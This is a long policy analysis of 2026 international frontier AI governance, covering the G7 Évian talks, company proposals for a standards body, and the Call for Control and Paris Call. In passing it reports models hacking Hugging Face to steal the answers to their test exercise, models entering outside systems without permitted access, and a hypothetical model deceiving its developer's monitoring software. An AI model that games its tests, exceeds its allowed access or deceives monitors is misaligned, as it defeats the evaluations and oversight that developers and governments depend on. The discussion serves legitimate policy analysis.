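Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules, according to two people who spoke to CNBC (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Constantin reports that Canada supported the coalition. Hassabis also described a different idea, "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally work closely with other democracies.

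Altman proposed an international forum that would establish "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial expert analysis of what models can do, and give nations a place to cooperate. He did not say the United States should lead it.

Larkfield's experiment with novices and its hypothetical model, Heron, shows how a forum and a coalition could differ. A forum could decide how to run such an experiment and publish an expert opinion on the result. Each government would decide how to respond, so France might require filters while Brazil did not. Members of a coalition could agree to ban the sale of Heron in their countries until it passed, with Washington having the most say over the pass mark. They could also reserve benefits, such as early access to American models, for countries that applied the rule. A coalition could therefore enforce more than a forum, but its members would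 depend more on the United States.

In practice the two camps were closer than this. All three executives urged Western powers to keep democracies ahead in AI, Axios reports, and Altman said that OpenAI would be governed by American law. A forum that sets globally accepted standards would seem to need China, but Altman did not mention inviting it in his reported remarks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said afterwards that leaders and executives were "coalescing" around a forum, although the forum was his own company's proposal. The reported remarks do not specify which models a standard would cover, what result would trigger action or what would follow a breach.

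Mensch was suspicious of the whole approach. He told Politico that American companies tend to ask others to trust them while they write standards at home and then export them. A company becomes unassailable abroad, he said, "by owning the standards and enforcing them". This concern about regulatory capture across borders is worth taking seriously because, as Al Majalla notes, large companies can pay for tests, audits and legal advice much more easily than small ones. Mensch also has a commercial interest, since Mistral competes with the Americans and is one of the Seoul signatories that have published no safety policy. His objection is strongest against a body whose rules only American companies help to write, and weaker against common tests, because without them European customers have to take each developer's word for what its model can do.

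### The trusted-partner idea

A trusted-partner scheme would have let selected foreign partners use models that the United States withholds from others abroad. The executive order of 2 June had already used the term, and at Évian the question was whether allies could qualify. Reuters reported that the partners could be countries or companies that would use the models to strengthen their cybersecurity against rivals such as China.

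It matters a great deal whether the trusted partners are countries or companies. A French power company, for example, might want Mythos 5 to search its control software for flaws. If France were a trusted partner, the company might qualify automatically, along with thousands of smaller French firms. But the United States would then have to rely on the French government to keep out any firm secretly working for Chinese intelligence. If the United States approved companies individually, it could check the power company's owners and staff itself. That process would be slower, though, and would favour companies with good contacts in Washington. The French government would also have little say over which French companies received protection.

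Al Majalla says the conditions are likely to be rules on use and oversight that the United States finds acceptable. For example, the power company might have to use the model only on its own systems and let someone inspect its logs. The governments published no conditions, so these details are guesses.

Under either version, Washington decides who is trusted. Al Majalla warns that this would divide the West into tiers, with some allies getting broad access, some limited access and some none. It would also give the United States something to bargain with in unrelated disputes. The scheme would still have been better for allies than the ban, because a power company with conditional access to Mythos can fix flaws it might otherwise miss. It would do less about their other worry, that Washington could cut them off overnight. Allies would need a promise of notice, reasons and a way to appeal to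 address that worry, and no account of the talks mentions such a promise.

### How China entered the talks

The guests mentioned China several times, according to one participant's notes, which Politico saw. They feared it was becoming a real competitor, partly because it has the energy supplies needed to build the most powerful models. Victor Riparbelli, who runs Synthesia, said afterwards that the G7 and its allies had to "band together" to beat autocratic countries in the AI race.

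Europeans used the same fear to argue for access. Unnamed sources told The National that the way to stop China from catching up was to let trusted partners exchange innovations. The argument is clever because it presents a concession to Europe as a measure against China, but it is less convincing as security policy, since each additional user creates another possible route for theft or distillation. The United States would have to believe that the allies' stronger defences were worth that risk.

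The argument for standards changed in a similar way. At Seoul and in the European code, the main concern was the harm a frontier model could do, whoever made it. At Évian, Macron told reporters that better regulation was needed to keep such a model from "falling into the hands of an authoritarian regime".

These are different problems, although they share some solutions. Good security for a model's parameters prevents theft by both criminals and the Chinese government. But Heron's biology filters guard against dangerous users in any country, and everyone would be safer if Chinese developers used similar ones. Keeping Heron out of China does not stop people in Canada from misusing it. And if the G7 presents its standards as part of a race against China, Chinese developers have less reason to adopt them. Bitter points out that the framework discussed at Évian excludes China, which casts doubt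 on its claim to universal legitimacy.

The worry about electricity makes common standards harder to argue for. No testing standard can give the West more power stations, and if China can expand its computing capacity faster, a two-month delay for testing looks like a greater disadvantage. Fear of China may nevertheless have made the conversation possible. The Trump administration had little enthusiasm for international regulation, but it could discuss standards as a way to protect an American lead.

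### What the leaders signed

Press reports tended to run together the texts the leaders signed, Macron's announcement and the ideas that people merely discussed. The table separates them.

| Proposal | Who put it forward | Status when the summit ended |
|---|---|---|
| Common methods for assessing AI's effects on minors | G7 leaders | Recognised in a signed text |
| Talks on AI among finance ministers and central banks | G7 leaders | Requested in a signed text |
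| More information sharing by the G7 cyber expert group | G7 leaders | Requested in a signed text |
| Platform for democracies to define standards | Macron | Announced |
| Coalition or standards body led by the United States | Amodei and Hassabis | Discussed |
| International forum for testing | Altman | Discussed |
| Access for trusted partners | Several governments | Discussed |

The signed wording on evaluations comes from the leaders' call on protecting children and young people online, which the Prime Minister of Canada published. It states that research and policy benefit from sharing data and from "impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" of AI models and algorithmic systems "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". Bitter quotes this wording without the clause about minors' safety and describes it as a unanimous agreement. The text does not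 cover a test of whether Heron helps novices make a pathogen, but a reader of Bitter could easily conclude that the G7 had agreed to common tests for frontier models.

Even on minors, the commitment is modest. The leaders promised to work with others to support research and evaluations, and asked their ministers to assess progress by the end of the year. They did not specify who would run the tests or what result would count as a pass. The commitment could still be a useful precedent, because governments that learn to compare how chatbots respond to a 14-year-old will have solved some of the problems with prompts and grading that the testing institutes found.

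The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) mentions frontier models. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI. They also ask the G7 cyber expert group, which consists of specialists from financial authorities, to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate". These requests may help banks prepare for models that are good at hacking, but they place no duty on the companies that build those models. In a separate passage on supply chains, which mentions neither China nor AI, the leaders say they want to address "technology leakage" in critical technologies.

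Macron's platform does not appear in either text. He told reporters that "a couple of democracies" would use it to cooperate and agree on standards, and Politico reported that a ministerial meeting in September would work out its form. He did not say publicly which democracies would join or whether companies would have a vote. The Policy Center for the New South concludes that the summit created no formal institution.

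### What happened by December

Access to Anthropic's models improved first. Macron had expected progress within weeks, and on 30 June the United States withdrew its controls on them. Pressure from allies may have helped, but the known terms of the deal concern Anthropic's own conduct, and only approved American organisations initially regained access to Mythos 5. The administration then kept its rules on trusted partners secret, and no G7 government appears to have announced a trusted-partner agreement, so a foreign company still cannot look up whether it qualifies or how to apply.

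Common standards made slower progress. In early September, innovation ministers from the G20, a larger group of major economies that includes China, met in North Carolina. They called on countries to avoid regulations that would hinder technological innovation, including in AI, according to Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026). A voluntary testing standard would be compatible with that statement, but opponents of anything stronger can quote it.

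In September Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, backed a more ambitious idea, a global "technology stability" body that he compared to the Financial Stability Board. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and relies on its members to carry out its recommendations. On 22 September the Canadian AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed the idea with G7 counterparts that day, and that the new body would evaluate models before their release, according to CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The proposal is closer to Altman's forum than to the coalition Canada had supported in June, though Altman's forum would not necessarily have tested every model before release.

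The formal follow-up took place online on 20 October, a month later than planned, according to 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026), a Japanese news report. Digital ministers or representatives from all seven countries, including the United States, took part, along with the EU and the OECD. France issued a chair's statement, in which the host summarises the discussion, instead of a joint declaration like the one in May.

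The statement goes further on frontier models than the leaders' texts did. It describes two groups of risks. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and the second is misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The ministers discussed precautions that developers could take at every stage, including before release. The statement also calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. If the members acted on this, a report like Larkfield's about Heron's deception might reach other governments. California's law does not provide for such sharing.

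The statement relies on existing bodies and processes to carry this out: the network of testing institutes, the international and European standards bodies, an OECD working group and the Hiroshima reporting framework. By October, 31 organisations had responded to the Hiroshima framework, up from 19 in April 2025. All of this depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.

The Japanese account of the statement mentions neither Macron's platform nor trusted partners. The closest equivalent to the platform is a dedicated high-level group, which the statement lists as one possible way to improve coordination. The G7 currently divides the subject among four groups, for digital policy, cybersecurity, financial regulation and foreign affairs. If a model began attacking banks in several countries, all four might need to act at once, and the new group could bring them together. It would be a useful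 emergency contact, but it would not write standards for developers. France did propose an international platform at the meeting, but it was for research on the risks young people face online.

France then worked on frontier safety with a smaller group. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, has the support of Canada and several frontier developers, but the United States did not sign it, according to The Next Web.

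## The companies' plans for a standards body

By mid-July 2026, a month after the lunch at Évian, the heads of the three leading frontier developers had each published a plan for overseeing models like theirs. All three gave the American government a central role, but by late September their companies were preparing a standards body without its involvement.

### Three written plans

The earliest plan, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), appeared on 2 June. It would make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the main federal institution for frontier safety. The White House had just given the NSA the leading role, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) points out. Congress would first give CAISI money, specialists and access to classified computers. Developers of the most capable models would then have to submit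 them for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Sam Altman also proposed an international forum in the Financial Times on 1 July, this time calling for the United States to lead it. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow them.

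Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June. He models his plan on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety. An outside body would test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. Anthropic's summary, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. In the summary, unlike the essay, the developer runs the tests and an outside evaluator reviews them.

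In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July), Hassabis proposed a new body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would provide most of its funding. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier. Developers would help design the tests at first, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train for them.

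| | Hassabis | Altman and OpenAI | Amodei and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the tests** | The new body | CAISI | Developers or evaluators, under standards from government and industry |
| **Who runs them** | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | CAISI, plus assessors it certifies | A government agency or authorised private evaluators |
| **Mandatory** | Later, for release in the United States | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | Yes |
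| **Washington's role** | Oversees the body | Runs the tests but cannot block a release | Can block or reverse a release |
| **How other countries join** | Unspecified; he hopes for an international consensus | By following the forum's rules in return for technology | By meeting the standards of a coalition that shares chips |

Suppose Larkfield wants to release its hypothetical model, Heron, without filters on dangerous biology. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would advise against this, and Larkfield could ignore the advice if it published the findings and its response. Under Amodei's plan, the government could stop the release. Hassabis' body could do little in its voluntary phase, when developers would share models up to 30 days before release. In the mandatory phase, Larkfield could not sell Heron in the United States until the model passed.

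The plans agree less than the press coverage suggested. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) and *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) report that all three men want a body that can restrict access to dangerous models. Altman's forum might withhold technology from countries that break its rules, but OpenAI's domestic plan leaves every release decision to the developer.

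Google, which owns Hassabis' company, had already suggested a similar body in June. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls it a frontier AI regulatory organization. The organization would begin with annual audits of whether each developer had followed its own safety framework, and the audit reports would stay confidential. These audits could show whether Larkfield kept to its thresholds, but not whether the thresholds were sensible.

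Google also has the most practical suggestion about other countries. Governments would sign reciprocity agreements, so that a model verified by the American body would automatically count as verified abroad. This would spare developers from repeating the same tests in every market. But France, for example, would have to accept tests it had not designed, which is close to what Arthur Mensch of Mistral complained about at Évian. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes instead that each country test its own companies' models and recognise the others' approvals. That would suit Britain, which has a capable testing institute, but a country with no frontier developer would have nothing to test and would just accept other countries' decisions.

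### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis hoped to have his standards body running by the end of the year and was encouraged by his talks with the Trump administration, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which the regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to a Bloomberg report that Thomas cites. But a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration, and the companies went ahead without federal oversight.

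OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan reports that the planning group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

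The companies have not said publicly who would fund the Authority. With no government involved, the money would presumably come from the founders and any later members. That could pay for good staff, since Thomas estimates that a skilled AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than a government agency can usually offer. But if three companies provide most of the budget, each can seriously damage the Authority by leaving.

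In October the White House and some of the leading companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation and a positive step in many ways, but says it leaves other questions open. The administration therefore seems comfortable with self-regulation in principle, though it did not agree to supervise the companies' body.

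As of early December, the Authority does not appear to have opened, and the companies do not appear to have announced a chief executive. The launch period they gave in September runs into 2027, so the Authority is not late.

### What the Authority would take from FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public must belong to it and fund it. It writes rules for them, inspects their records and investigates complaints. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and an expelled firm loses its access to the public market.

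The SEC, a government agency, supervises FINRA. It reviews FINRA's rules and can add to them or delete parts. A firm that disputes a penalty can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Cato Institute (2026) calls the SEC the "public backstop" of the system. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so the industry governors cannot outvote the public ones.

The table compares these features with Hassabis' plan and with what is known about the Authority.

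| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis' plan | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Compulsory | Voluntary review, then a condition of release | Three founders; no known way to compel others |
| **Funding** | Industry | Mostly industry | Not disclosed |
| **Board** | Majority of public governors | Includes independent experts | Not disclosed |
| **Examinations** | Inspects firms itself | Tests models with federal agencies | Sets standards and certifies auditors |
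| **Penalties** | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the American market, later | Not disclosed |
| **Public supervisor** | SEC | A federal agency | None |

Like FINRA, the Authority would have an industry write its own rules, but it would lack the compulsion and supervision that give FINRA's rules their force. If a brokerage refuses an inspection, FINRA can put it out of business. If Larkfield joined the Authority and then refused to have Heron tested, the Authority could probably do no more than expel it and say why, and Larkfield could go on selling Heron. Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer could avoid the embarrassment of expulsion by never joining.

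The founders cannot fix this by writing stricter rules. Thomas explains that American courts do not let a private body make binding law unless a government agency approves its rules. The Authority could bind its members by contract, but it would need a statute to bind anyone else.

The standards body could gain some force indirectly. Thomas suggests that the federal government buy AI only from developers that meet the body's standards, once CAISI has approved them. Banks and insurers could make similar demands. If enough large customers asked for a certificate, Larkfield might find it cheaper to take the test than to lose the sales. This pressure would work best on companies that sell to businesses, and would hardly affect a developer that gives its model away.

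### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's outline

While the three companies planned their private body, Anthropic was also trying to get binding rules from Congress. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

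It also looks weaker than Anthropic's own June framework, in which officials could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Imminence is much harder to prove. Officials could use Heron's test results to show that the model helps novices make a pathogen. But a novice might need months to do it, and officials might not know of anyone who was trying, so a judge could reasonably find the danger serious but not imminent.

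However, a good argument for the bill's court requirement is that it would have made the Commerce Department explain to a judge the danger it did not specify in its June letter to Anthropic.

The bill would also have overridden some state laws. In June, Anthropic had argued that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as its framework. The company conceded that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

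In November, Amodei asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced a delay in Anthropic's own training. He outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

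The outline would let the government intervene much earlier than the bill's court test seems to allow. Power over training could address harm that occurs before release, such as the Hugging Face hack. But officials would have to judge a model before anyone could test the finished version. They would need either to predict accurately what a training run will produce or to have evaluators close enough to the work to notice problems as they develop. The need for such evaluators may be why Amodei wants them inside the companies.

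### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). When Amodei's June essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance.

Suspicion of all three companies is reasonable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's plan describes the override of state laws in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that everything else depends on. If Congress overrode state laws first, OpenAI would be free of California's rules before a working federal system replaced them. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*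 objects that Google proposes a special regulator only for national-security dangers and leaves chatbots largely to existing law, and so helps decide what counts as an AI problem.

Thomas replies that good design can limit capture. Independent governors should outnumber industry ones by two or three, and new governors should need approval from both groups. The public supervisor, not the members, should decide which companies the rules cover. Thomas also expects rivals to police one another, because each rule burdens some companies more than others, and those burdened least will want it enforced.

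This last argument is weaker for a body with three founders. Google may welcome an audit of OpenAI, but both companies would benefit from a test that is expensive for a fourth company. The Authority also has no supervisor to set the membership rules or reject a bad standard. The capture argument is therefore stronger against the companies' own body than against the plan Sacks was criticising. Amodei's outline would give power to the government and restrict Anthropic's own training. It could still help Anthropic if the rules hurt its rivals more, but Congress would write the rules and could change them.

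Conservatives disagree about self-regulators. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published an argument for abolishing them, which called them an "administrative state inside the administrative state". A year later, the Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defended one for frontier AI, arguing that the technology moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking.

### Costs for small developers

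A complicated certification process would cost start-ups and open-source developers a larger share of their income than it would cost OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

The companies answer that small developers would be exempt. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, while Anthropic's framework would exempt companies below both of its financial limits. If a start-up with $100 million in revenue and a $600 million research budget trained a model as dangerous as Heron, Anthropic's framework would not cover the company, so the model would not need outside review. Hassabis' body would cover the model as soon as its benchmark scores were high enough. His approach is safer, but it does little to help small companies that build frontier models, which are the ones that most threaten the incumbents.

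Thomas thinks such a start-up should be a member, because it would then have a vote on the rules, and taking part costs little compared with training a frontier model. This argument is convincing for a company that trains its own model but not for a small business that downloads someone else's. Under Thomas's plan, an American company could use an open-weight model only if the model had passed the required tests, and the company would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. To keep the cost down, the supervisor could test popular models at public expense and publish a list of the ones that pass.

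### Agreements among competitors

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. Developers take little legal risk by agreeing on how to grade a biology test for their models, since industries often write technical standards together. Agreeing to delay their next models by three months would be much riskier legally, even for safety reasons, because customers would go without products that the companies would otherwise have competed to release.

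The problem is greatest for the most ambitious part of Hassabis' plan, which would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. A body created by Congress could receive an exemption for this, but the Authority as planned has none.

In its June plan, OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can share information about threats, tests and incidents. Thomas wants Congress to write an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, exempt from antitrust liability. Doing so would bring the government back into the arrangement. Without such protection, the Authority will probably limit itself to tests, reporting and auditors, and avoid agreements about when to release or train a model.

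### Whether governments should accept the offer

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the G7 should accept the executives' proposal for common standards, but that governments and civil society should help write them and somebody should enforce them, since a voluntary standard is "only a suggestion". The article also calls for rules on how the companies treat smaller firms, such as fair access to computing power. Brookings is an American think tank whose donors include Google and Meta.

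The precedents for the standards body come from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and may blacklist countries that ignore them, which makes banks wary of those countries. The Basel III rules set how much capital banks must hold, and each country's bank regulator enforces them.

As reported in September, the Authority includes neither change. The companies could reply to Brookings that a voluntary body can start within months, while an enforceable one needs legislation, and that they had already tried and failed to get federal oversight. That is a fair defence of starting without the federal government, but not of leaving out civil society, which the companies could include without anyone's permission.

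The Basel banking rules work because almost every country has a regulator with power over its banks, but few countries have an equivalent for frontier models. The European Union has one in the European Commission, which could give the Authority's work legal weight without waiting for Congress. If it judged the Authority's auditors independent enough, it could accept their reports as evidence that a developer had met its duties under the AI Act. A developer that failed the audit would then have to satisfy the Commission in some other way or risk a fine.

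## The Call for Control and the Paris Call

In the summer of 2026, while American companies were discussing their own standards body, models from two of them broke into the computer systems of real organisations during tests. The incidents prompted two declarations, neither of which the United States or China signed. In the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, published on 21 September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing and a possible international institution. In the Paris Call of 9 November, a different group of governments made joint promises with companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

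### Accidents during testing

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, describes the incidents in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their exercise, and some Anthropic models entered outside systems. Neither group of models was supposed to have internet access. Barrot considers it naive to assume that governments know about every such incident.

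A standard that applies only when a company releases a model would not have prevented these accidents. More testing could cause more of them unless developers also get better at isolating the models they test. Both declarations call for wider reporting of incidents, but only the Paris Call covers what developers do with a model during training and internal use.

### What the Call for Control asks for

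The office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call for Control during the annual gathering of the UN General Assembly. The list of signatories in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) begins with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, followed by Stubb and the Finnish prime minister. They and the other leaders make three requests:

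1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

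The first request is addressed to the wrong party, because only governments can make a test mandatory for a company that doesn't want it. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer of Heron, could write a protocol that requires its staff to run the test, but it could also rewrite the protocol a month later, as real companies have done with their safety frameworks. The second request doesn't ask governments to pass a law requiring the test.

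The third request is more original, since no pledge, code or law in the earlier sections has an equivalent. If the institution's threshold were a doubling of novices' success at a simulated biological attack, Heron's result would trigger a meeting of states. But the leaders did not say who would set the threshold or run the test, or what the states could do once they had met. They asked only that UN members "explore" the idea, so a leader could sign without deciding whether such an institution should exist.

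The published list has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission, and Finland has two signatories. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the count at 21 countries. One more country may have signed, or the new figure may count the two Finnish leaders separately. The statement remains open to other leaders.

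Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries to sign at the launch. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* warns against treating a missing signature as opposition. France, Britain and Japan all signed the Paris Call seven weeks later, which supports this warning.

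None of the three leading frontier developers is based in a country that signed the Call for Control, so its signatories were mostly asking foreign companies to accept a burden. This made the text easier to sign and probably helps explain why it is more demanding than the one companies later signed in Paris.

### The United Nations track

Two days after the Call for Control, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting because of the summer's incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI attended in person, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face took part remotely.

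The executives asked governments to constrain their industry. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted countries to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Both warned against letting one company or country hold too much of the technology's power.

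Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected the idea, telling the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or "constrain it with new global governance structure". He offered allies a share in the technology's benefits instead. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), although it had not signed the Call for Control. The next section examines the organisation China has proposed for this purpose.

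The Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but each of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. The Council therefore can't impose a rule on frontier developers unless the two countries that host most of them both agree. Executives and governments can still state their positions publicly there, and the September meeting showed that the heads of two American companies wanted more international control than their own government did.

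The UN's other work on AI is advisory. Under agreements from 2024, the UN set up an independent scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in July. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a page from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe, describes the panel's June 2026 warning that AI could do catastrophic damage, with or without a malicious person behind it. On 23 November the secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres cannot compel anyone to meet this deadline, but people can judge in November 2027 whether governments have met it, whereas neither declaration contains a date.

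### The Paris Call, clause by clause

About 50 people joined President Macron's meeting on 9 November, in Paris or by video. Macron named three priorities: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers (Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*). The text the Dutch government published covers all three, but its wording ranges from firm commitments to agreement that something might be worth exploring.

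| Subject | What the signatories promise | Conditions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| **Common evaluation framework** | To establish one, supported by shared technical standards and tools | No date, no shared limit on risk |
| **Published results** | To publish findings in a standard format and create a public repository | "Non-sensitive" findings only; no date, no named host |
| **Safety standards** | To comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Depends on each country having such standards |
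| **Disclosure** | Developers will disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | No date or required level of detail |
| **Outside evaluation** | Developers will support qualified independent evaluators | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| **Shutdown** | Developers will build mechanisms to restrict, pause or shut down models | Only operations "within their control"; no rule on when to use them |
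| **Incident alerts** | To share information and develop early warning systems | No deadline, no named recipient |
| **Whistleblowers** | Governments will offer secure, confidential channels | Concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds; no date |
| **Liability** | Governments recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage | No promise to legislate |

The common framework would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories want the network of testing institutes to help make methods and results comparable and available to countries in different regions. This is realistic, since the network has already published guidance on automated tests. Deciding what to do with the results is harder. If Britain and France both found that Heron quadrupled novices' success, the Paris Call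 would not determine whether Larkfield could release the model.

The condition on publishing results could exclude most of the results that matter. Larkfield might publish Heron's scores on general knowledge but withhold the biology experiment, because its details could help an attacker. That could be right, but the signatories do not say who decides. They also say only that the repository "could" contain testing tools and results.

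The shutdown clause is the most relevant to the summer's incidents because it covers training and internal use. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to accidents during research, but the Paris Call clearly does. Larkfield has promised to have a way to stop Heron if it started attacking an outside company during a test, but hasn't promised to notice the attack or to stop Heron within a certain time. The mechanism would also fail if Heron had copied itself to a computer that Larkfield doesn't control, and it wouldn't work on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

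Developers make no firm promise about those copies. They only "acknowledge" the risk that someone will remove a model's safeguards, including by abliteration, which edits a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. They reasonably add that efforts to address this risk should preserve the benefits of open-weight models, but they don't explain how.

The promise of "strict compliance" sounds like the strongest in the document. How much it adds depends on where a company operates:

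- In France, Finland and the Netherlands, developers must obey the AI Act anyway. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have also signed the European code, whose rules on outside evaluation are stricter than those of the Paris Call.
- In the United States, the federal review framework is voluntary and secret, so an American company has few national standards to comply with.
- In countries that have not yet adopted a standard, the promise could become useful later. If Canada turned the network's methods into a national standard, OpenAI could not easily refuse to follow it after promising strict compliance.

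The Paris Call is broader on incidents than the existing laws but commits its signatories to much less. They see value in companies and governments sharing information about "AI control incidents" and other warning signs of serious harm. Heron's deception of Larkfield's monitoring software would fit this description well, although it seemed to fit none of the reporting categories in the European code. But Larkfield would face no deadline for telling anyone, because the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help and what it might cover.

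The whistleblower clause is a firm commitment by governments. An engineer at OpenAI in San Francisco could perhaps report a danger through a British or French channel. But if the company then fired the engineer, neither government could do much, because the United States has made no such commitment under the Paris Call.

The Paris Call is weaker than the Call for Control on testing and institutions. It replaces mandatory testing before release with outside evaluation where appropriate, and the proposed international institution with a possible "cooperation mechanism". In return, it has the signatures of companies that would have to carry it out. It also adds clauses on shutdown, whistleblowers and liability.

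### Reconciling the lists of signatories

Early press reports listed six governments and ten companies, which matches the list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The next morning, the Dutch government published a list of nine governments and nine companies.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments on both lists** | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six |
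| **Further governments** | None | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| **Companies on both lists** | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia | The same nine |
| **Further companies** | Sakana AI | None |
| **Civil society groups** | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

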